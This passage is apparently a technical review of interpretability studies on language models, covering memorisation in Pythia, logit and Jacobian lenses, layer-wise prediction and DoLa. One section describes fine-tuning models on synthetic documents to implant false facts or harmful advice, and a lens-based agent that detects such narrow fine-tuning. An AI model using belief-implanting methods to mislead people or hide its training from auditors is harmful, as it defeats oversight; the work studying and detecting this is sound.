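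Exact recall takes longer, and only about half of the memorised sequences pass the 32-token test by the middle of training. Simple arithmetic explains much of the delay. If a model gets each token right 80% of the time, independently, it will complete 32 in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. It needs about 98% accuracy per token to succeed half the time. The "refining" of the third phase therefore includes much of what the usual definition counts as memorisation. (The test is also sensitive to small numerical differences. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised by the same models.)

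To compare memorisation with generalisation, Eichin and colleagues used BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones. The scores levelled off at about the time most memorised tokens had become predictable. They date this to around step 10,000 in one part of the paper and step 5,000 in another, but the two overlap on either date. They conclude that memorisation and generalisation develop in parallel.

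The addition model behaved differently, learning the rule first and the false answers later. Part of the reason may be that Pythia's memorised sequences are mostly ordinary English, so better grammar both raises the BLiMP score and helps the model predict the sequences. The model got over 40% of the controls' tokens right without memorising them, which suggests how large this effect is. Grammar is also only the most basic kind of generalisation, and the small Pythia models were still gaining and losing facts such as Japan's capital well after step 10,000. Eichin and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to false labels.

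### Where Pythia stores what it memorises

In Pythia-1B, the loss on memorised sequences was most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where alignment was also highest. Feed-forward networks had the highest alignment of any component type. But recited text was also most exposed to forgetting in the lowest layers (0 to 3), where updates from other training data and from weight decay worked against it. This may be why a model needs to see such text many times. The updates worked against recollected text much less. Forgetting was weaker in the larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay even slightly favoured memorised text on average. Weight decay therefore doesn't always remove memories, although it did in the small modular-addition networks.

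Eichin and colleagues tested where memorised sequences are stored by zeroing the parameters with the largest estimated influence on them, excluding the embeddings. In Pythia-1B, removing well under a thousandth of the parameters stopped nearly all exact recall, while the smaller removals raised the loss on the control sequences by less than 0.1. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head in the lower layers was enough.

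The parameters whose removal stopped recall were mostly in attention, although the feed-forward networks had shown the highest alignment. One explanation is that the attention head brings together the information needed for recall, while the feed-forward networks store much of the text. Removing a component can stop recall even if that component stores none of the text.

In the addition model, the false answers depended most on changes in the higher layers' feed-forward activations. Pythia's recall seems to depend on lower layers, but the two studies measured different things. Eichin and colleagues located the weights whose changes lower the loss, and a change in a low layer can affect the output through every layer above it. Their result is compatible with the lens curves of Chen and colleagues, in which the memorised words become readable in late layers. Running the logit lens on the same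 sequences at each Pythia checkpoint would show whether the layer where the words become readable shifts as the model memorises them.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. If the dataset is narrow, the model may fit it in ways that spill over into unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, detect this with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. It runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of web text and averages the difference between their hidden states:

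$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right)$$

Here $x_n$ is a text and $j$ is one of its first five token positions. The states come from the middle layer.

Averaging makes the trace visible because changes that depend on the text largely cancel, leaving the shift that the fine-tuned model makes whatever it reads. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the state by (1.1, 0.4) on one text, (0.6, −0.5) on another and (0.7, 0.1) on a third. The average is (0.8, 0). With the unembedding from the three-word example, this average shift gives *cat* a logit of 0.8, *dog* 0 and *the* −0.8, so the fine-tuning probably involved cats.

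Minder and colleagues decoded the average difference with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which gave better results. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats a few words in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. It replaces the hidden state at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference and records which token the model predicts next. They also revealed the difference's content by adding it to the model's states during generation, which produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

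They applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game about a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. Between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens related to the fine-tuning topic. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web text had no particular connection with finance. The percentages are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of the five positions, and another language model chose the scaling that gave the most coherent list. However, the average states of either model on its own gave far fewer relevant tokens.

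In a more practical test, a GPT-5 agent had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned on. Given the lens results and five questions to ask the models, it identified the general topic in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent given 50 questions but no lens results.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) still treats the method as state of the art, and found that a newer technique, which uses sentences to describe differences, did worse than it on models trained to misbehave. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies the method at every layer and adds a version that decodes the difference with the Jacobian lens.

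### Is the trace a form of overfitting?

Minder and colleagues suspect that it is. If every fine-tuning document concerns cake baking, the model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking all the time, without first checking what the text is about. They tested this by removing the shift from the fine-tuned model:

$$\tilde h=h^{\text{tuned}}-P\left(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}}\right)$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta_j$. The edited state matches the original model in that one direction and the fine-tuned model in all others.

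The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, so the shift helped there. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift was harmful. It rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B, but comparable edits in unrelated directions also raised it.

This fits a broad definition of overfitting, but Raschka's model differed in that it got worse on unseen text from the same short story. Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuning data with general web text, which is a different kind of text. A constant lean towards baking would probably also help on new documents about baking, and if so, the model has specialised rather than memorised its examples. Measuring the edit's effect on held-out documents from the fine-tuning set would distinguish specialisation from memorisation.

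They also tried to prevent the shift by mixing between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of unrelated web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Even 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B they removed it. With 40,000 samples, the GPT-5 agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. With 80,000, adding the difference to the model's states had almost no effect on its writing, although some relevant tokens remained readable in Qwen3 1.7B.

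This supports their explanation, because a constant bias towards one topic stops helping when the training text varies. But the mixing also made the models, especially Llama, learn the false facts less well, and the trace may be weaker partly for that reason. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no trace, which suggests that the effect comes from narrow datasets rather than from fine-tuning in general.

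The shift caused by fine-tuning has no close counterpart in the addition model, whose memorised answers appeared only for particular sums. The shift is present from the first few tokens of any text, before there is a question to answer. It reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, but not whether the model would still compute the true answer if asked.

### Whether a model still registers a false fact as false

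Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned 25 copies of the model, each on 10,000 synthetic documents that presented one false fact as true. They then counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens output for the middle layers while a model wrote about a fact. These words appeared often when the original model wrote about a false fact. In a fine-tuned copy, they still appeared often for other false facts, but not for the one it had learned.

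This result does not necessarily contradict the addition result, in which Du and colleagues could still read part of the true answer beneath the memorised one. Sutradhar and Roger searched for the word "false" rather than the true fact, and a model could represent the fact in its middle layers without representing that word.

The training also differed. Each false sum was an isolated exception among thousands of correct ones, for which the rule for addition still worked. The false facts came with 10,000 consistent documents that described their consequences. Such a fact is closer to ordinary knowledge than to an exception, and nothing else in the fine-tuning data supported the true version.

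The flag can be missing even when a model hasn't memorised the particular fact. Sutradhar and Roger trained another model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a tag at the start of the prompt. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the words for falsity stayed just as rare. The model had never seen documents about that fact, so it must have learned to accept whatever the tag contains in general.

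### Recalled benchmark answers in Qwen

Memorised answers can also be correct, as when a model has seen a mathematics benchmark during training. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on such benchmarks after reinforcement learning that rewarded random or even wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that this training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at retrieving answers it had memorised. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the model's perplexity on the answers fell during this training, while its perplexity on the full text rose. Both perplexities rose in LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

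Yan and colleagues used the logit lens on one MATH-500 question whose answer is 4, comparing a run that answered correctly with one that answered 3. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0. In the correct run, a signal for the answer appeared at layer 19, dipped at layers 21 and 22, and returned at layer 23, where the feed-forward network added a strong signal for "4". The same sequence appeared for two more questions. In LLaMA and OLMo, the answer's probability stayed negligible until the last few layers, whether or not the model was right.

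The controls behave like most models in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, and Qwen is the exception. Its pattern also differs from that of the addition model, in which the memorised answer appeared last. But 4 is both the memorised answer and the correct one, so the lens results don't distinguish recall from calculation. A few examples are weak evidence, and the lens may work better on Qwen's middle layers than on those of the other two families. A closer control would apply the lens to Qwen on questions from LiveMathBench, which are unlikely to be in its training data.

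The failed run is more relevant to overwriting, because the feed-forward networks at layers 23 to 25 still wrote "4" but the model answered 3. Yan and colleagues attribute the failure to the weaker signal at layer 19. However, they sampled the two runs separately, so the model may already have written different working before it reached the answer. Whatever the cause, the model in this run did not give the memorised answer, "4", whereas the addition model did give its memorised answer.

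Tests on the weights give broader evidence. Yan and colleagues selected questions that the model got wrong before the reinforcement learning and right afterwards, then restored the original feed-forward weights in a few layers:

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

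Layers 18 to 20 account for more of the gain than layers 21 and 22, which fits the early signal at layer 19. On LiveMathBench, restoring the same layers left accuracy at 70%. But keeping only the new weights in layers 18 to 22 gave 46% on MinervaMath, below the original model's accuracy, so these layers can't produce the gain alone. The last row also casts doubt on the selection, because the original model got 78% of the MATH-500 questions right even though it had supposedly failed them earlier. Many of those earlier errors must have been due to chance in sampling, and the questions affected are weak evidence about recovered memories.

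The findings extend only partly to a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Its lens readings showed a similar rise, dip and return, but copying activations from the trained model into the original one did not distinguish the middle layers from the others.

### A right answer that the prompt overrides

The closest large-model match to late overwriting comes from *In-Context Fixation* (2026), though it involves no memorised label. The paper examines classification prompts that begin with examples whose labels can lead the model away from the right answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens gave the right answer almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but 0% of the time by layer 14. A Pythia model showed the same change more gradually.

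This is a much clearer reversal than in the addition model, where the true digit was readable only about half the time. But the cause is different, since the wrong answer here comes from the prompt and the weights don't need to store it. A model can evidently override a right answer in its upper layers without having overfitted.

Accuracy in the control prompts also dropped, to 49%, so the misleading labels don't explain all of the fall. Activation patching gives evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. Copying activations into the five most important layers recovered 89.2% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Three of those layers (7, 9 and 10) come before the point where the lens readings diverge, so the override may begin before it is visible in the predictions.

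## Layer predictions in large language models during ordinary inference

In the smallest GPT-2, predictions improve gradually over 12 layers. Larger models could improve their predictions gradually too, with a smaller change at each layer, or use their extra layers for other kinds of computation. Two other findings from small models might not hold in larger ones. In the addition model, later layers overwrite right answers, and in the triangle model, a lens can read intermediate results.

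### Frequent words in the first layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer, the top-1 predictions are mostly very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of them are among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replace about 80% of these common-token predictions, and nearly all of the first-layer predictions from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens.

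Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In their view, a model with little context does best by proposing a common word, which later layers correct. But the pattern depends on the readout. With the logit lens, most early predictions are rare tokens, much like the "producing" and "business" it gave for Pythia-70M.

The tuned lens would predict common words even from a state that contained no information, because its best forecast of the output would then be how often each token appears on average. An early "the" may therefore mean only that the lens can't yet forecast anything more specific. To check for bias in the lens, Gupta and colleagues trained a version in which "the" counted about a thousandth as much. "The" was still the second most common top-1 prediction in the early layers, so the lens probably hadn't just over-learned it. But this doesn't show that later layers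 treat "the" as a candidate and reject it.

Gupta and colleagues found better evidence of separate stages with activation patching, which needs no lens. Pythia-6.9B answered multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D, and classified film reviews as "positive" or "negative". They copied the state at the answer position from a review prompt into a multiple-choice prompt. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The state therefore came to determine the kind of answer somewhere between those two layers.

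### When predictions settle

The same study recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's final choice first. Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B both have 32 layers, and the averages are approximate:

| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 20 |
| Correct one-token fact | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer correct fact | 25 | 25 |

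In an answer of several tokens, the later tokens become the top prediction at earlier layers. For three-token facts such as "New York City", the first token becomes Pythia's top prediction at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12.

The early appearance of "the" is partly an effect of the measure. If the lens shows "the" by default, it is right from the start whenever the model's final choice is "the". Gupta and colleagues found the same ordering when they recorded the last time each token became the top prediction, but that measure has the same problem, since a correct default guess never has to change. This effect can't explain the differences between facts, because names are rarely default guesses.

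*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* tested the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B by skipping them one at a time on ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model affected the current prediction but had little effect on the computation for later tokens. These layers therefore seem mostly to adjust the next-token probabilities rather than produce results for later use. Intermediate predictions, read with the logit lens, also began to approach the final one around the middle of the model.

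The same paper tested whether deeper models do different computations by training linear maps from each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers, although this comparison covers only one pair of models.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured the transition at four sizes of Qwen2.5. They used three criteria: the layer where updates start to reinforce the state instead of opposing it, the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the output falls below half its maximum, and the layer where its top five tokens begin to overlap substantially with the final five. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models on school mathematics, as a share of total depth:

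| Parameters | Layers | Updates reinforce the state | KL divergence halves | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The shares change little with model size, but the choice of criterion moves the transition by up to 27 percentage points. Both logit-lens criteria put it late, perhaps because earlier states are in coordinates that the lens can't decode. These criteria can also be unstable. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason, the KL criterion put the transition at 7% of depth on school mathematics and 89% on competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability.

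Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more layers for harder tasks, whereas Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use depth according to difficulty. Both could be right, because Gupta and colleagues followed individual kinds of token, while Hu and colleagues compared whole tasks. The solution to a competition problem contains many easy tokens, such as "the" and copied numbers, so a task's average may barely change even if a few difficult tokens settle much later.

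Training may also affect how a model uses its layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that 244-million-parameter models trained from scratch on mathematics did use deeper layers for later steps. They used more of their layers when the training loss left out the question, similar to the answer-only loss that the triangle model needed. The evidence is only four examples, but it suggests that the pattern in Llama isn't a fixed limit of transformers.

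### Counting letters

A model that fails at a simple task might have the right answer in its middle layers and lose it in later layers. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that this happens when models count letters. They tested 12 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, half of them instruction-tuned. They used 10,000 prompts of the form "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the right answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3.

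The models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen mostly gave one fixed answer, usually 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly. Yet linear probes on the state at the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, including when the model answered wrongly. The probes were tested on words they had not been trained on.

These two accuracies aren't directly comparable. Each probe handled one letter and chose only among zero and the counts found in at least 1,000 words. For a rare letter, the probe might have had just two options, so guessing would have been right half the time. The probe may also be adding up letter counts that the state stores separately for each piece of a word, so the model itself may not have counted the letters. At the end of the prompt, where the model must answer, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B fell below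 80%.

For the later layers, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers per model and measured

$$\Delta_p=P(\text{answer given})-P(\text{right answer})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's feed-forward network widened this gap by about 4 percentage points. In the last layer, attention widened it by 9 points and the feed-forward network by 8. In LLaMA3.2-3B, the last feed-forward network added about 7.5 points and attention only 0.2. Datta and colleagues call these components "negative circuits" that suppress the right answer. They report similar patterns in the larger and instruction-tuned models.

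However, the gap can widen without any suppression. Suppose the lens assigns a probability of 0.01 to both the right and wrong counts in a middle layer, and the final output assigns them 0.30 and 0.60. The gap has grown from 0 to 0.30, but the right answer's probability has also risen. Since all these examples end in a wrong answer, the gap must be positive at the end, and most predictions only become readable in late layers. The addition model provided clearer evidence of overwriting, because the true digit was often the top prediction at an earlier layer.

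Activation patching gives some support to the suppression account. Copying the output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from a normal prompt into an altered one reduced the model's preference for the normal prompt's correct answer. But this test used only prompts on which the model initially favoured the correct count, so the result may not explain the failures. Datta and colleagues did not test whether removing the supposedly harmful components makes the models count better.

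### False demonstrations

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, removed late components, and accuracy improved considerably in one model. They gave models a classification task preceded by up to 40 worked examples. The examples had correct labels in one condition and consistently switched labels in the other, where every vegetable might be labelled "sport", for instance. The study covered 11 models and 14 datasets, with 1,000 prompts for each combination of model and dataset.

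Accuracy with correct and false examples was similar in the early layers and then diverged. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Correct examples continued to improve accuracy after that point, while false ones reduced it. Halawi and colleagues then removed all the later layers, or only their attention heads. The table gives average accuracy, after a correction for each model's bias towards particular labels:

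| Model (last layer kept intact) | False labels: full model | Later layers removed | Later attention removed | Correct labels: full model | Later layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (30) | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J (16) | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (32) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Removing GPT-J's later layers raises its accuracy by 10 percentage points with false labels and lowers it by only 1.5 with correct ones. Removing just the attention heads has almost the same effect. The other two models gain only 2.7 and 0.9 points from removing whole layers, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Halawi and colleagues also report that in each of the 11 models some earlier layer outperforms the last, but choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes this more likely. The middle layers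 are also only partly resistant to false labels. At layer 16, GPT-J was still 16 points less accurate with false labels than with correct ones.

"Overthinking the Truth" traces part of GPT-J's drop in accuracy after false examples to particular attention heads. It uses a small made-up dataset to find heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current one. Removing the top five heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and false examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, with little effect on accuracy after correct examples. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. On the made-up dataset, the selected heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's.

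Forty consistent examples could reasonably define a new meaning for each label, so following the switched labels isn't necessarily a mistake. To test whether the model was just learning a new code, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task. The middle layers then did no better than chance, so their earlier success depended on the labels' usual meanings. Those meanings do conflict with the switched examples, but whether the late layers are "overthinking" or following instructions depends on what the user wanted.

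The logit lens works poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on them with the tuned lens. On a sentence-comparison task, the accuracy of BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B given false examples peaked at about 40–45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. The tuned lens could bias the measurement toward this result by predicting the usual label, but the logit lens shows the same decline in other models. Late layers therefore replace right answers in some large models. *In-Context Fixation* also found this with misleading labels.

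### Two-hop questions in Gemma

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B two-hop questions such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the bridge entity is Texas and the answer is Austin. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly, which were 25 of 46 about U.S. cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere, where the bridge entity is a country.

With the Jacobian lens, "Texas" is among the top five words at the "Dallas" token from layer 6 of 34. It also appears at the last token, "is", from layer 23, followed by "Austin" at layer 26. The state appeared before the capital at the last token in 92% of the U.S. questions. This order looks like a short version of the triangle model's staircase.

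To find out where the model uses the state, Zahedi and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" inside individual hidden states:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot d_{\text{old}})\,d_{\text{old}}+s\,|h\cdot d_{\text{old}}|\,d_{\text{new}}$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are unit-length directions for the two words, taken from a lens. The edit removes the part of the state along the old direction and adds $s$ times as much along the new one. If the state's component for "Texas" is 2 and $s=4$, the edit adds 8 units of "California". An edit succeeded if the model then gave the new state's capital, Sacramento. The table shows results for 40 pairs of each kind, with the layer chosen for the highest success:

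| Edit | U.S. | World |
|---|---|---|
| State or country at the city token, Jacobian lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same edit with logit lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| City itself, such as Dallas to Oakland | 65% | 85% |
| State or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random edits never succeeded. Changing the state worked better than changing the city, which suggests that the layers above use the state to find the capital. The choice of layer wasn't critical in a related set of edits, where choosing it on half the pairs and testing on the rest changed success by at most 5 points.

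On the Dallas question, the failed edit at the last token made the model answer "California", so the altered information affected the output, but the model didn't turn it into a capital. Jacobian lens directions also work poorly for changing what a last token predicts until the upper layers. Copying whole states avoids that problem. Zahedi and colleagues copied states from the same question about Oakland into the Dallas run. Copying them at the city token changed the answer up to layer 24 but not from layer 25 onward, while copying them at the last token changed it only from layer 25 onward. So although "Texas" was readable at the last token in layers 23 and 24, replacing the whole state there didn't change the answer.

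The world questions show that a reading can also miss a step the model can use. In 77% of them, the capital appeared at the last token no later than the country, as it would if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital. Yet changing the country at the city token redirected 98% of the answers. The model may have both a direct route and one through the country, and the edit, made at four times the original strength, may have overpowered the direct one. If so, the edit shows that the model can find the capital from the country, but not how much it normally relies on doing so.

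### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Many chat models write out their reasoning before answering. At each token, a transformer can only use that token and earlier ones, so the hidden states at the question's tokens can't contain anything from the later reasoning. If the final answer can be read from those states, the model must have produced some information about it while processing the question.

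Zahedi and colleagues gave 400 questions to Gemma-3-4B and asked it to think step by step. They kept the 258 it answered correctly and checked whether either lens ranked the correct answer first at any layer and token before the reasoning began. As a control, they did the same for a plausible wrong answer.

| Type of question | Correctly answered | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 80 | 89% | 92% |
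| Two linked facts | 44 | 39% | 43% |
| Deduction or tracking changes | 73 | 53% | 63% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% |

The wrong answer came first in at most 5% of cases for the first three types, so chance explains little of their success. For example, when the model was asked for the capital of the country with the Sydney Opera House, the Jacobian lens's top word at the question mark was "Canberra" from layer 25, before the model wrote "Australia". In the ordering puzzles, however, wrong answers were readable more often (16–20%) than right ones, which suggests that the model worked out the order while writing.

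The early answer might still not affect the final one, because the model could work it out again in the written steps. Zahedi and colleagues did not edit the hidden states in this experiment. Replacing "Canberra" with another capital in the question's hidden states would show whether the reasoning or the final answer changes to match.

### Uneven results with DoLa

If later layers add factual knowledge, comparing them with earlier layers might help a model choose the right answer. DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", does this with the logit lens. At each step it finds the earlier layer $P$ whose prediction differs most from the final one and scores each token by

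$$\log\frac{q_L(\text{token})}{q_P(\text{token})}$$

where $q_L$ and $q_P$ are the probabilities from the final layer and from layer $P$. A threshold excludes tokens that the final layer considers very unlikely. Suppose the final layer gives "Sydney" 0.50 and "Canberra" 0.40, while the earlier layer gives them 0.25 and 0.05. The ratios are 2 and 8, so DoLa chooses "Canberra". But if the earlier layer gives both 0.001, the ratios are 500 and 400, and "Sydney" stays ahead.

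Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods for changing a model's behaviour on up to 36 models from 14 families. They tested DoLa on ten of these models, from seven families. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with misconceptions, and FACTOR asks models to pick the factually correct continuation of a news text. The table gives accuracy without and with DoLa, using its best settings on each test:

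| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26% → 32% | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 29% | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% → 25% | 67% → 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 35% | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 82% → 82% |

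Only the original Llama improved clearly on both tests, and it belongs to the one family in which DoLa's inventors had reported results. Da Silva and colleagues suggest a reason why other models gained less. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer, as in the second Sydney example. But this also happened in Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which DoLa did help, so it can't fully explain why DoLa didn't help others.

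The other two methods use hidden states or attention outputs instead of the logit lens, and they were also unreliable. Both extract a vector from prompts with worked examples and insert it into a run without examples to make the model perform the same task. "Function vectors" reached 90% of five-example accuracy in only 52% of model-task combinations, even after a search for good settings. "Task vectors" did so in 35%. The differences between models are therefore not limited to the logit lens.

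Size doesn't explain the differences between models either. Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B have the same number of layers and a similar design, but DoLa improved only the first model's performance on TruthfulQA. Da Silva and colleagues found no consistent link between the differences and architectural features such as the number of layers or attention heads. Gemma 2 9B stood out because the logit lens gave its top token a probability of nearly 1 even in early layers. The researchers noted that its training involved imitating another model's outputs, but they did not test whether this was the cause.

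Comparing one small model with one large model can't show what scale changes, because two models of the same size may differ just as much. Comparisons within a family, like those of Hu and colleagues, isolate size better, but several families are needed to see whether the result is general. The two-hop edits on Gemma-3-4B show that a large model can find a capital through an intermediate state at the city token, but not that other models do so or that the change at layer 25 occurs at the same relative depth in them.
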